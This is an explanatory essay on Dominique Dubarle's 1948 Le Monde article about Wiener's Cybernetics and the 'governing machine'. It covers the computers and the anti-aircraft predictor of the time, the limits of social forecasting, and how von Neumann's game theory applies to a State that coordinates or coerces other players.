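# Dominique Dubarle's 1948 article on cybernetics and the governing machine

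## What was the article, and who wrote it?

"Une nouvelle science : la cybernétique. Vers la machine à gouverner…" ("A new science: cybernetics. Towards the governing machine…") is a newspaper article by the French Dominican friar and philosopher Dominique Dubarle, published in the Paris daily *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. It introduced French readers to the electronic calculating machines of the time and to *Cybernetics*, a book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener that had come out two months earlier. In the last part of the article, Dubarle imagined the governing machine of the title, a state apparatus that would collect information about society, forecast how society would develop and choose political decisions accordingly. He did not expect it soon, and he feared what a society would have to become for the machine to work. He compared the outcome to the Leviathan, the sovereign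 state that Thomas Hobbes had pictured in 1651 as an artificial man.

English readers know the article mostly from the extracts that Wiener translated in his second book, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). It also has a place in the history of computing in France. In *La machine à gouverner*, Mathieu Triclot (2010) ranks it among the very first articles in the general press on the calculators that came out of the war, and among the first public reactions anywhere to *Cybernetics*.

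### Dubarle in 1948

Dubarle (1907–1987) was forty-one in 1948. He came from Biviers, a village near Grenoble, became a priest in 1931 and received his doctorate in philosophy and theology in 1933. He had been professor of philosophy at the Institut Catholique de Paris since 1944. According to Futuribles' short biography, *DUBARLE Dominique*, he trained in mathematical logic and the epistemology of science, the study of how the sciences arrive at knowledge.

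Few people in France had that background. According to Pierre Mounier-Kuhn's *Logic and Computing in France* (2015), mathematical logic was nearly absent from French academic life in the early 1950s and remote from the concerns of the people who designed and used computers. Dubarle was following it closely, and in 1948 he also published a study of the last philosophical work of Jean Cavaillès, the philosopher of mathematics and Resistance leader whom the Germans had shot in 1944.

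Dubarle later recalled attending some of the meetings at which scientists, from 1945 on, discussed their political responsibilities. The scientists thought a world government was becoming necessary and wanted science to have a part in it. In the *Le Monde* article, Dubarle also considers a single government for the whole planet, as one of two settings in which the machine might operate.

### Wiener's book

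Wiener wrote *Cybernetics* because Enrique Freymann, the director of the Paris publishing house Hermann, proposed it. The two had lunch in Paris in the spring of 1947, when Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was in France for a mathematical congress at Nancy. Wiener talked about his work on control in machines and living bodies, and Freymann suggested a book. According to Christopher Johnson's *'French' Cybernetics* (2014), Freymann had the manuscript three months later. Wiener had written it over the summer in Mexico, while staying with his friend and collaborator, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

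MIT then tried to stop the French edition because Wiener was under contract to its press. The two sides settled on joint publication, with Hermann keeping the international rights. Hermann in Paris, the Technology Press in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and John Wiley in New York therefore published the first edition together. It ran to 194 pages, according to the bibliography in Monoskop's *Cybernetics*, and Triclot dates it to 22 October 1948. Neither Wiener nor Freymann expected it to sell well, which is understandable for a book that alternates between hard mathematics and philosophical prose, but it went through five reprintings in six months.

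Wiener's book was in English only, even in the Paris edition, and no French translation appeared until 2014. Parisians could buy it as early as Americans could, but they needed English and a good deal of mathematics to read it. Dubarle had both, and his article appeared sixty-seven days after the book. Triclot finds only a handful of earlier notices: *Scientific American* and *Newsweek* in November, and *Time* on 27 December, one day before Dubarle's article in *Le Monde*. The *Scientific American* piece was Wiener's own adaptation of the book, so even fewer of these were reviews.

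### Cybernetics and feedback

Cybernetics is Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Jérôme Segal (2009) finds two central ideas in it, that the principles of regulation are the same everywhere and that the notion of information characterises them. The field never had very clear borders. The subject was already in fashion when the physicist Louis de Broglie remarked, in *Sens philosophique et portée pratique de la Cybernétique* (1951), that it was not easy to define precisely.

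Feedback means using the measured result of an action to correct the next action. A thermostat measures the temperature, turns the heating on if the room is colder than the setting, and then measures again. A heater on a timer has no feedback, because it runs for an hour every morning whatever the temperature. Time's unsigned review, *In Man's Image*, used the thermostat as an example, along with the governor that James Watt invented for the steam engine in 1788. As the engine speeds up, a pair of weights on the governor swings outwards, and this movement partly closes the steam valve. Someone reaching for a glass does much the same thing by watching the gap between hand and glass and closing it.

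These examples also show why Wiener grouped control and communication together. The reading on a thermometer carries almost no energy, yet it determines what the furnace does. The measuring part sends a signal to the working part, and an engineer can study that signal without considering whether it travels along a wire or a nerve.

Wiener first considered basing the name on the Greek *angelos* (messenger), but rejected it because of its association with angels and chose *kubernētēs* (steersman) instead. He did not know that the French physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used *cybernétique* in 1834 for the science of government. The French verb *gouverner* comes from the same Greek root through Latin, so a French reader who knew the etymology could associate the word with politics from the start. Dubarle does not mention Ampère.

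French writers had more trouble with the word "control". Johnson points out that the French *contrôle* usually means checking something after the event, whereas the English word means directing it, and that French writers in the 1950s used several terms for the idea. Dubarle already made a similar division in 1948, using *contrôle* for the parts of a calculating machine that handle the details of a process and *conduite* for the parts that direct the whole operation. He also used *conduite* for the rational steering of human affairs.

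Dubarle presents the new science as the discovery and systematic use of analogies between fields that had seemed far apart, above all between the calculating machine and the nervous system. The article contains no term for feedback. Someone who read only *Le Monde* would have learned a good deal about computers but rather little about feedback, the idea that Wiener's engineering readers cared about most.

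### The computers of 1948

Dubarle's first paragraph describes the new American machines and what they could do. They took up more than a hundred square metres and performed millions of elementary operations in a very short time, such as adding or multiplying twenty-digit numbers. They linked these operations automatically to solve equations that would have taken a trained team years. A machine could compute the trajectory of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to reach its target. A skilled human calculator needed at least two days, which makes the machine about two thousand times faster if those are eight-hour days.

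Dubarle names no particular machine. The size and the ballistics work he describes fit ENIAC, which the US Army had funded to compute firing tables. But ENIAC counted in decimal, and the machine Dubarle describes works in binary, with a pulse in a circuit standing for 1 and no pulse for 0, so his description is probably a composite.

Triclot writes that at the end of 1948 there was almost no computer worthy of the name in the world, and certainly none in France. The phrase "worthy of the name" depends on a distinction, then just emerging, between calculators and computers. ENIAC was originally a calculator that operators rewired for each new problem. A computer in the present sense holds its program in memory, so it can carry out any calculation for which someone can write a program. The British mathematician Alan Turing had worked out the logic of such a universal machine in the 1930s. The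 first one to run was probably a prototype at Manchester, in June 1948. Cambridge's EDSAC, which Krakowiak (2016), in *Histoire de l'informatique*, counts as the first stored-program computer, was not ready until 1949.

Triclot thinks that Dubarle saw half of this change. Dubarle understood that the machines were meant to process information and that arithmetic was only one use of them, which was remarkable in 1948. But the article does not discuss the universal machine, apart from a remark in parentheses that the wiring can change automatically during a calculation.

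France had no computers yet, despite the demand for them. After the Liberation, laboratories swamped the CNRS, the national research agency, with requests for calculating machines, according to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, *Louis Couffignal*. In 1946 the CNRS founded the Institut Blaise Pascal and gave its digital laboratory to Couffignal, a mathematician. He toured the American projects and came home convinced that their approach was wrong. He wanted a machine organised like an office of human calculators, doing several parts of the work at once, without a large memory or a stored program. *Couffignal Decides against Building a Stored-Program Computer in France*, an entry in an online history of information, dates this choice to 1947 and blames it for France's falling behind Britain and the United States. Mounier-Kuhn (1989) records in *The Institut Blaise-Pascal (1946-1969) from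 Couffignal's Machine to Artificial Intelligence* that Couffignal never managed to build the machine, and the project ended in 1952. The country's first computer came from a private company, the Société d'Électronique et d'Automatisme, whose designers wrote their technical reports between 1950 and 1952.

Dubarle was describing machines that he could not have seen at work in his own country. Triclot suggests that he probably drew on Wiener's book and on a few articles that Couffignal and two colleagues had published in 1947 and 1948 in the popular science magazine *Atomes*. Dubarle calls computers *machines mathématiques* because French did not yet have a word for them. *Ordinateur* dates from 1955, when IBM wanted a name to distinguish its latest machines from ordinary calculators.

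### Copies of the text

The article appeared on page 3 of *Le Monde*. It was reprinted in the journal *Culture Technique* in 1990 (issue 21, pages 47 to 49), and in the futures-studies journal *Futuribles* as a "future of yesteryear". A full transcription is online in *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble collective hostile to digital technology. The pamphlet sets the article beside a 1980 *Le Monde* column on computerised files.

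The transcription comes from a scan and has the usual errors. Some are obvious, such as "du Teste" for "du reste" and "cru moins" for "au moins". One subheading has the ungrammatical "pensée probabilité". Alexandre Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, quotes it as "pensée probabiliste" (probabilistic thought), which must be right, since Dubarle uses that phrase in the body of the article.

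Triclot quotes the 1990 reprint at length, so many of the main passages in the transcription can be checked against Triclot's quotations. The two versions differ in small words, but none of the differences affects the argument. In the transcription, Dubarle dreams of a time when "la machine à gouverner" would make up for the failings of politicians; in Triclot's quotation it is "une machine à gouverner". The transcription calls injustice "la seule condition possible" of mass happiness, and Triclot leaves out "possible". Hobbes's Leviathan is an "agréable" joke in one and an "aimable" joke in the other. Triclot also quotes one phrase twice, with its two verbs in a different order each time, so at least some of the variants are copying errors rather than differences between the printings. The transcription is probably the safer guide to the exact wording, once its scanning errors are corrected.

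The headline appears in several forms. In Futuribles it ends with a question mark, and in the transcription with three dots. Johnson cites it as "Vers une machine à gouverner le monde" ("Towards a machine to govern the world") and combines the newspaper's date with the reprint's page numbers.

### Headlines and plan

The byline reads "P. Dubarle", with P. for *Père*, Father. Under the headline stands a question: will the mechanical manipulation of human reactions one day create "le meilleur des mondes"? The phrase means the best of worlds, and it is also the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Five subheadings follow in a row:

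- The first great relays of the human brain
- Surpassing the nervous system
- The processes of probabilistic thought
- A prodigious "game of man"
- Towards the statistical happiness (?) of the masses

The question mark in the last headline is in the original. An editor at *Le Monde* may have written these headlines, but "statistical happiness" is Dubarle's own expression. He means well-being that holds on average for the masses, whatever happens to particular people.

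The article runs to about two thousand words, in eleven paragraphs in the transcription. Seven of them, two thirds of the length, are about machines. Dubarle first mentions Wiener's book in the fifth paragraph, where he calls it extraordinary and describes it as the birth certificate of a new science. The article is thin as a review. Dubarle does not go through the book's chapters, and he exaggerates when he describes Wiener as one of the chief builders of the large calculating machines. Wiener's wartime project was the predictor, a device for estimating where a plane would be when an anti-aircraft shell arrived. Dubarle then compares the parts of a calculating machine with those of the nervous system over two paragraphs.

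The remaining four paragraphs are about government. Dubarle introduces the governing machine, explains why it seems possible in theory, and then discusses the obstacles and the political conditions under which it might still work. He closes by suggesting that the teams creating cybernetics might add a few serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. He moves from calculators to the State through a list of other machines, some of them already in use, which he gives near the beginning of the article.

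## How does the article get from calculating machines to a machine that governs?

Dubarle's argument starts with speed. He says a machine can calculate the path of a shell in thirty seconds, while the same work takes two days by hand. These figures are about right for ENIAC. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* also gives thirty seconds for the machine, but twelve hours for a person with a desk calculator. Tam's *Computers of the electronic revolution* puts the manual work at twenty hours, or two and a half working days. Dubarle's remark that the machine finishes before the shell lands probably goes back to ENIAC's dedication ceremony, where, according to *Demonstrations of Computing Power*, the machine took twenty seconds to compute a thirty-second flight.

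Speed matters to the rest of the argument because a forecast is useless if it arrives after the event. Dubarle expected faster and cheaper machines before long, and he thought the invention was probably more important than nuclear energy and the atomic bomb. Since even a fast calculator only calculates, he connects it to politics by presenting it as one member of a larger family of machines.

### Five kinds of machine

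The family has five other members. The last column of the table lists where Dubarle probably found each of them, according to Triclot.

| Machine | Task | State in 1948, according to Dubarle | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aid | Lets a blind person read print by ear | Under study | Wiener |
| Automatic bibliography | Finds what the world's libraries hold on any question | Under study | Couffignal |
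| Predictor | Estimates where an aircraft will probably be | In use | Wiener |
| Management machine | Runs a postal-cheque centre, later perhaps a bank | Conceivable | Couffignal |
| Chess player | Beats players of average strength | Conceivable | Wiener |

The attributions are not all certain. Wiener also mentions automatic bibliography in *Cybernetics*, where he reports a proposal by the American engineer Vannevar Bush for mechanical aids to searching large bodies of material. Wiener adds, as Dubarle does not, that a machine cannot find a book under an unfamiliar heading unless somebody has already noticed that the heading applies to the book. Dubarle also credits the chess-playing machine with more skill than Wiener does. Wiener's machine would look two or three moves ahead and almost certainly lose to a careful player of any real skill, while Dubarle's would defeat any plan that depended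 on foreseeing four or five moves.

Dubarle then says that the machines all collect data, work methodically on a definite problem and supply a solution, which they also carry out if necessary. He calls them machines for gathering and working up information, and says that the result may be a piece of knowledge or a decision. The article's argument depends on this definition, because it puts a machine that gathers information about a country and produces political decisions in the same class as a calculator or a chess-playing machine.

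The definition requires a definite problem. The post office has rules for what counts as a correct payment, and a gunner wants to hit the plane. Governments have no such agreed test of success, and Dubarle does not say who would set the problem for the governing machine.

Triclot praises the definition but notes that it leaves out the universal machine. One such computer could replace every machine on the list, since it could keep bank accounts or play chess depending on its program. Dubarle instead has a separate machine for each task. Some are digital, while the predictor was analogue, representing quantities by continuous magnitudes such as voltages. Somebody would therefore have to design and build a new machine for governing.

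### Couffignal's office

According to Triclot, the model for this equipment was the office, as it was for Couffignal's calculating machine. Couffignal saw arranging the machine's parts as above all a problem in the scientific organisation of work. In his February 1948 article in *Atomes*, the machine would record intermediate results on a tape in the order in which later stages of the calculation would need them, much as clerks in a well-run office leave papers in the right pile for the next clerk. Couffignal expected this to remove the need for an electronic memory, which he thought no engineer had yet designed well. Different stages could run at the same time, so he thought his machine would be at least as fast as the American ones. It had no conditional branching, the ability to choose the next step according to the result of the last.

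According to PATSTEC, a French inventory of scientific heritage, Couffignal had already thought in 1942 of connecting two ordinary office calculating machines, a Sanders-Octoplex and a Monroe.

Triclot argues that the governing machine repeats on the scale of the world what Couffignal was attempting in a laboratory. Couffignal copied the organisation of an office into a machine, whereas Dubarle imagined a machine that would organise everyone. The comparison fits the postal-cheque centre and the bank very well, but it fits the rest of the article less well, because the calculator Dubarle describes in detail has memory organs, which Couffignal wanted to do without. Dubarle may have taken that part from Wiener or from accounts of the American machines. One such account was available in French, an illustrated article by the physicist Léon Brillouin called "Les grandes machines mathématiques",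 which PATSTEC's *Actes de colloque* lists as published in November 1947. Dubarle uses the same phrase in his first sentence, though "machines mathématiques" was common enough that this proves little.

### The comparison with the nervous system

Before turning to government, Dubarle matches the calculating machine with the nervous system part by part:

- the organs that record the data correspond to nerve endings, since both work on an all-or-nothing principle
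- the circuits that carry pulses correspond to neurons
- the relays that combine pulses correspond to synapses, the junctions between neurons
- the organs of local control correspond to ganglia, clusters of nerve cells outside the brain
- memory, programming and general direction correspond to the central nervous system

The comparison of neurons with relays comes from Wiener. A neuron either fires or stays at rest, just as a binary digit is either 1 or 0. Whether it fires depends on how many of the neurons connected to it have fired within a very short time. Wiener, unlike Dubarle, warned that this was perhaps an oversimplification, because some synapses inhibit firing and others may count for more than their neighbours.

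Dubarle extends the comparison to mental illness. A blown circuit produces a wrong result, and a fault in the control circuits can disorganise a whole part of the calculation. A flaw in the program can cause what he calls real madness, in which the machine keeps doing absurd work until somebody stops it. In a chapter on the subject, Wiener describes a high-speed calculator that enters a circular process nobody seems able to stop. The operators first clear its memory. If that fails, they shake the machine or give it a large electrical impulse, and if that fails too, they disconnect the faulty part. Wiener compares these remedies with sleep, shock treatment and brain surgery, but he refuses to attribute any particular mental illness to a particular defect in the brain as a computing machine.

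Dubarle moves straight from the analogy with the brain to "the rational conduct of human processes", which he calls one of the most fascinating prospects that it opens. The analogy makes the idea of a machine doing mental work less strange. But even a perfect copy of a brain would not necessarily be able to forecast what millions of other brains will do, since people themselves forecast politics badly. Dubarle therefore needs separate evidence for forecasting, and he looks for it in the predictor. He does not return to the mad machine when he discusses the State, and the dangers he describes at the end of the article come from a governing machine that works.

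### The forecasting half of the governing machine

Dubarle limits the machine to collective life, and within that to matters that seem to show some statistical regularity. His examples are economic phenomena and changes in public opinion. He first imagines a machine for the economy, with three inputs and one output. The inputs are:

- information about the situation, such as figures on production and markets
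- the average psychology of the people concerned
- the measures that the authorities could take at that moment

The machine's output is the most probable course of events. Dubarle gives no formula, but his idea can be written as P(*y* | *x*, *a*, *u*), the probability of a development *y* given the information *x*, average psychology *a* and a possible measure *u*. The machine estimates this probability for each development and reports the developments for which it is highest. It can repeat this for every available measure, so a government considering a tax on bread would see one forecast with the tax and another without it.

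The measures make this a machine for governing, because without them it could help people foresee events but not change them. Dubarle turns to the mathematical theory of games for a way to choose between the forecasts. He then extends the idea to a "State apparatus" that would cover all political decisions, either in a world of several States or under a single world government. The second case seems to him much simpler.

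The development that the machine identifies as most probable may still be unlikely. If three outcomes have probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, a machine that reports only the first will be wrong more often than right. The design also treats average psychology as a known quantity, like the output of coal. If people change their behaviour because they know the forecast, the machine needs a rule for how they react as well as an average. Dubarle takes up this difficulty later in the article.

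Dubarle recognises that forecasts about people can only be probable. The calculators of his day followed exact, deterministic schemes, whereas a machine for human affairs would have to adopt "probabilistic thought". He writes that this makes the task much more complicated but not impossible, and he offers the machine that guides anti-aircraft fire as proof.

### The predictor as proof

A gunner who aims at an aircraft's present position will miss, because the aircraft moves a long way while the shell is in the air. Dubarle describes the predictor's problem as finding the pilot's most probable position at a later moment, given the type of aircraft, its recent course, and the fact that the pilot knows somebody is shooting at him.

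The pilot can turn only within limits. Wiener explains in *Cybernetics* that a sudden turn at high speed can break up the plane or make him lose consciousness. Even a moderate turn takes time to change the plane's position, because the controls change its acceleration first and then its velocity. A frightened pilot is also likely to fall back on the manoeuvres he has practised. Najafi and Galison (2003) point out in *The Ontology of the Enemy* that the project's success depended partly on the kind of enemy Wiener imagined at the controls.

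Wiener's method was to treat the flight as a series of numbers and look for regularities in it. In the version that he tested in 1942, the predictor took eleven readings of each coordinate of the plane's position, one for every second from ten seconds ago to now, and combined them to estimate the coordinate twenty seconds ahead:

*x̂*(*t* + 20) = *w*₀*x*(*t*) + *w*₁*x*(*t* − 1) + … + *w*₁₀*x*(*t* − 10)

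The weights *w* determine how much each reading counts. Wiener chose them to minimize the average squared error, using statistics on how closely the plane's movement at one moment was related to its movement some seconds later.

The method used probability to forecast what a person would do, which is why Dubarle could cite it, but it did not work well enough to be worth building. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) compared it with a much simpler rule, which extended a straight line through the plane's position ten seconds ago and its position now. Using records of two test flights, he counted any burst within forty yards as a hit. On the flight from which he had derived the weights, his method scored 43 hits and the straight line 41. On the other flight, his method scored 48 and the straight line 53. A revised method, which used statistics from both flights,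 did no better in January 1943. It scored 23 hits to the straight line's 22 on the first flight, and 49 to 55 on the second.

The test flights were approximately level and straight. Wiener concluded that when a pilot took deliberate evasive action, particularly at 10,000 feet or more, the path was "much too curved" for any worthwhile prediction, except possibly with small guns at very short range. This is a problem for Dubarle because the pilot he describes knows that he is under fire.

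Dubarle could not have read these reports, which stayed confidential until 1960. He did have *Cybernetics*, and Wiener says in its introduction that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire had not justified building special apparatus to predict curved flight. Dubarle is right that predictors were in service, but they mostly assumed that the plane would fly straight, so they forecast its motion more than its pilot's decisions.

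The predictor still gives Dubarle's claim some support. Wiener's engineer, Julian Bigelow, built a laboratory apparatus in which a person tried to follow a moving spot of light using a control designed to feel misleading. The task was too hard to do accurately, and Wiener and Bigelow could predict the person's movements to a significant degree. People under tight constraints behave with some regularity, which is enough to support Dubarle's modest conclusion that forecasting human behaviour is not impossible in theory. But the experiment does little to show how far ahead, or how accurately, anyone could forecast it.

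### From one pilot to a whole society

The governing machine would have to forecast the behavior of millions of people over months or years. In one respect this is easier than forecasting what a single pilot will do, because individual differences can cancel out. If a million people each decide by tossing a coin, the share who choose heads will usually fall within a tenth of a percentage point of one half, even though no individual choice can be predicted. This is why Dubarle's restriction to phenomena with statistical regularity makes sense. But the differences cancel out only if people decide more or less independently. When people copy one another or all respond to the same news, their deviations add up instead, as often happens in markets and public opinion, Dubarle's two examples.

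Time is a bigger problem. Wiener had written in 1942 that statistical prediction works only if the statistics are reasonably stable, both within a series and from one series to another. He also required the method to work on flights other than the one used to design it. An air force can test this by sending up another plane. A government forecasting two years ahead from a century of records has only fifty separate two-year periods to learn from, and the economy is very different by the end of that century.

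Wiener made this objection himself in *Cybernetics*. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead had urged him to put much of his energy into social and economic problems. He sympathised, but did not share their hopes. He wrote that runs of social statistics are far too short, and that a longer series does not help if conditions changed along the way. Combining figures for the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process is of little use, as is combining figures for rubber from before and after the spread of the motor car. Social scientists also disturb what they study, so an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market. He expected the social sciences never to be accurate "to more than a very few decimal places", and he accused friends who hoped for more of excessive optimism.

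Dubarle therefore went well beyond Wiener's book when he took its predictor and chess player and applied them to the field in which Wiener had advised against high expectations. His article does not mention that advice, although he later raises a related difficulty of his own, that the rules of human affairs change over time. A reader of *Le Monde* could easily have supposed that the governing machine was Wiener's idea, or at least that it followed naturally from his book.

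Wiener connected cybernetics to society through feedback. He described society as held together by communication and full of circular processes. Dubarle's account has almost none of this. Some of his machines carry out their own solutions, but he never describes one checking the result. In the passage on forecasting, the machine takes in information and produces a probable future.

Omitting feedback makes the governing machine harder to build than necessary. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast because it responds when the room gets cold. A government could likewise try a measure, look at the result and adjust, which would take much less foresight than Dubarle's machine requires. But corrections that are too abrupt and too late can be dangerous. In Wiener's example of a ship's steering engine, they make the rudder overshoot first one way and then the other until the mechanism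 breaks down. A government that corrects prices this year using last year's figures could make the same mistake.

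## Could the State win at politics as a machine wins at chess?

A governing machine would have to choose what to do as well as make forecasts, and Dubarle argues in a single sentence that a machine could make such choices. Just as the predictor shows that forecasting is possible in theory, he writes, the chess machine is enough to show that a machine can find the most favourable decision, "at least within certain limits". He applies the chess example to government because he thinks the matters that governments deal with are comparable to games, in the sense in which the mathematician John von Neumann had studied them.

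A game in this sense is any situation with rules in which each player's result depends on what all the players choose, such as two shops setting their prices. Dubarle admits that politics is an awkward example because it has incomplete rules, a fairly large number of *meneurs* (leading players) and a lot of data to handle. He still claims that the machine would make the State the shrewdest player on each particular front and the sole supreme coordinator of all the separate decisions. The State could then force any other player, in any circumstances, to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. It would only have to play the game, without outside violence ("sans violence étrangère").

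### How the chess machine decides

No machine could play a full game of chess in 1948, so Dubarle was relying on the design in *Cybernetics*. Wiener's machine goes through all its legal moves and all the opponent's legal replies for a few moves ahead, and scores each line of play. Checkmating the opponent scores highest and being mated lowest, with captures and losses of pieces in between. The machine selects its move on the assumption that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the machine. Suppose that one move leads to positions worth +3 or −5, depending on the reply, and another to positions worth +1 or 0. The machine chooses the second move, because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −5.

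In principle a machine could carry on like this to the end of the game. Chess is finite, because its rules force a draw if a game goes on too long, and both players can see the whole board. A perfect way to play therefore exists, although nobody can write it down. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, counts 421 positions in the tree of possible games after a single move by each side, and the full tree is astronomically large. This fits Dubarle's "certain limits" well, since a machine that cannot search the whole tree can still search part of it and play a good move. He was right about chess, since a computer beat the world champion in a match in 1997.

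But several features of chess make it easier for a machine. It has two players, and whatever is good for one is bad for the other. Nothing is hidden, the rules stay the same, and neither player can gain by making a deal with the other. Politics has none of these features, so it matters which of them the mathematics depends on.

### Two players with opposed interests

Von Neumann showed in 1928 that the machine can do without one of them, the open board. Forgó explains the theorem with a penalty kick in football, where the kicker and goalkeeper must each choose a side before they know what the other will do. The table gives invented but plausible numbers of goals in ten attempts.

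| | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kick to the right** | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| **Kick to the middle** | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| **Kick to the left** | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A kicker who always shoots to the right will score only five in ten once the keeper notices. He does better by choosing at random, shooting right five times in twelve, left five times in twelve and down the middle the other two times. He then scores about 7.2 goals in ten wherever the keeper goes. A keeper who mixes his dives in the same proportions can hold any kicker to 7.2. Von Neumann proved that these two guarantees are equal in every game with two players, finitely many options and directly opposed interests. If *x* and *y* are the two players' mixtures and *A* is the table of results, then

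max over *x* of min over *y* of *xAy* = min over *y* of max over *x* of *xAy* = *v*

and *v* is the value of the game.

This minimax theorem would be convenient for a governing machine. The kicker does not have to forecast anything, because his 7.2 goals do not depend on the keeper's psychology. A State in this position could ignore the "average psychology" that Dubarle makes an input to the machine's forecasting half.

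However, a State and its citizens are rarely in this position. There are more than two of them, and their interests are only partly opposed, since they all lose from a famine and most gain from a good harvest.

### Three players and one prize

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern dealt with games of more than two players in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Once there are three players, two of them can form a coalition against the third. The simplest example is the majority game, in which three parties, A, B and C, have to divide a prize of 1. Any two of them can take the whole prize and share it as they like, while a party on its own gets 0.

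If A, B and C start with a third each, A and B can both do better by leaving C out and taking half each. C now has nothing, so it offers A 0.6 and keeps 0.4. That leaves B with nothing, so B offers C an even split, which C prefers to 0.4. A is now left out and can make B a better offer, so the bargaining has no natural end.

The same thing happens from any starting point. In every division somebody gets more than nothing, so the other two have less than 1 between them. They could have the whole 1 by combining, and can therefore both gain. It is also easy to show with algebra. For no pair to want to leave, all three of these conditions would have to hold:

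- *a* + *b* ≥ 1
- *a* + *c* ≥ 1
- *b* + *c* ≥ 1

Adding the inequalities gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 3, so the prize would have to be at least 1.5, but it is only 1. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on, and here it is empty.

Party A therefore has no best move of the kind a chess player has. Offering B half is a good idea if C does not outbid A, but C always can.

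Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for a stable set of divisions instead of a single one. Nisan (2021) restates their definition in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*. One division dominates another if it gives every member of some coalition more and that coalition can secure it by its own efforts. No division in a stable set dominates another in the set, and every division outside the set is dominated by one inside it.

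The three even splits (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½) form such a set. Going from the first split to the second would benefit only C, and C cannot make that change alone. Any other division leaves at least two parties with less than half each, and those two can agree to take half each.

Under the theory, two parties in the majority game may well share the prize equally and leave the third with nothing, but the theory does not determine which two. Forgó writes that von Neumann and Morgenstern left that to bargaining ability, outside forces or chance. They also accepted that a game can have many stable sets, and they interpreted each one as a standard of behaviour in a society. In another stable set of the majority game, A and B treat C as an outsider who always gets 0.1, and they may divide the remaining 0.9 in any way. A machine that knew only the rules of the game could not tell which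 standard of behaviour the players followed.

Later work found games with no stable set. Nisan describes a ten-player example that the mathematician William Lucas published in 1967. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* adds games with fourteen or more players that have neither a stable set nor a core.

Even when coalitions are ruled out, a three-player game may have no definite value. In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, Nash and Shapley (1950) studied a version of poker with only two kinds of hand, one size of bet, and no drawing or raising. They looked for equilibrium points, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The game had a definite value when the ante was no larger than the bet, or more than four times as large, but it had none in at least two cases in between.

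Dubarle could not have known these results, but the 1944 book was available, and Wiener had already warned in *Cybernetics* that games with many players are usually unstable. Dubarle says that having more leading players makes the calculation longer. This is true, since twenty players can form more than a million different coalitions. But the main difficulty is that "the most favourable decision" may no longer have a definite meaning, which faster calculation cannot fix.

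### The shrewdest player and the sole coordinator

The majority game can be used to compare the two privileges Dubarle gives the State. Let A be the State, and suppose first that its only privilege is to be the shrewdest player, with a machine that foresees every offer B and C might make. A still gets nothing on its own, and B and C can still combine against it. It will probably make fewer mistakes than they do, which helps in practice, but it cannot force either of them to accept a bad deal.

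Now suppose that the State is the sole coordinator, so B and C can only make agreements through it. A coalition of B and C is then worth 0, and the third condition above no longer applies. The other two, together with a total of 1, require *b* = 0 and *c* = 0. The State takes the entire prize, and no coalition can improve on that. If B asks for 0.1, the State can turn to C, who will accept 0.05 rather than get nothing, and an official could negotiate this without a computer.

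The State therefore gets its power from the privilege of coordination, which comes from a change in the rules. Somebody has to prevent B and C from dealing with each other. Dubarle speaks of enormous privileges "if they were scientifically acquired", but it is hard to see how science alone could provide this one.

The best argument for Dubarle is that the others might join the State voluntarily. If the machine alone could coordinate a complicated economy, firms would use it for the same reason that traders gather at one stock exchange. Triclot reads the passage roughly this way. He writes that once the mechanism is running, nobody can escape it, because only the supercalculator has both the data and the computing power, and it will always be right. That would make leaving hard. But B and C can still leave together if they find a rougher arrangement that suits them better, unless the State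 can stop them.

### The dilemma in numbers

Dubarle gives no example of ruin or cooperation, so here is an invented one. A trader earns 10 by following their own plan and 4 by following the State's. If the State withdraws the trader's credit, the trader goes bankrupt and loses 100. Without any threat, the trader follows their own plan. If the State is certain to withdraw credit in response, the trader cooperates, because earning 4 is better than losing 100.

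It does not even have to be certain. If the trader thinks that the State will withdraw its credit with probability *q*, then its own plan is worth

10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 10 − 110*q*

on average. This is less than 4 when *q* is more than 6/110, or about 5.5 per cent. A trader who cares about the average result will give in to a threat that it expects the State to carry out only one time in eighteen.

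Suppose the trader can borrow from a private bank that charges slightly more, so that losing the State's credit costs only 2. The trader then earns 8 by its own plan and ignores the State, however good the State's forecasts are. If the State had no control over credit, the machine would correctly predict the trader's refusal, and the State would have to pay the trader more than 6 to comply. If the State has the monopoly but no machine, the threat still works, because anyone can see without a computer that 4 is better than −100.

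The trader also has to believe the threat. Say the State receives 5 in taxes if the trader cooperates, 3 if the trader follows its own plan and nothing if the trader goes bankrupt. Once the trader has disobeyed, ruining it costs the State 3. A State that considered only this trader would not carry out the threat, and a trader who understood this would disobey. Being known as a perfect calculator would therefore weaken the State's threat. The State has more reason to carry it out if a thousand other traders are watching. If one bankruptcy frightens just two of them into cooperating, the State gains 4 in taxes and loses 3. The State could also make the threat believable by passing a law that withdraws credit automatically and leaves officials no choice.

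The machine would still be useful for finding out who disobeys. The probability that the State both notices the disobedience and acts on it is *q*. If the State can check only one trader in twenty, *q* is at most 5 per cent, so the trader's own plan is worth at least 4.5 and the trader takes the risk. If it checks one in ten and always acts, the plan is worth −1 and the trader cooperates. In this example the State gains more from the machine's ability to collect information than from its skill at games.

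### Is this "without violence"?

*Étrangère* here means foreign to the game, so Dubarle is saying that the State would not have to go outside the game to get its way. This leaves open how much people might suffer inside it. In the example, no police officer visits the trader, but in practice banking law, backed by courts and police, keeps other lenders from stepping in. Whatever prevents B and C from making a deal also depends on courts and police. The State can make its move without force because it has already used force, or the threat of it, to set up the rules.

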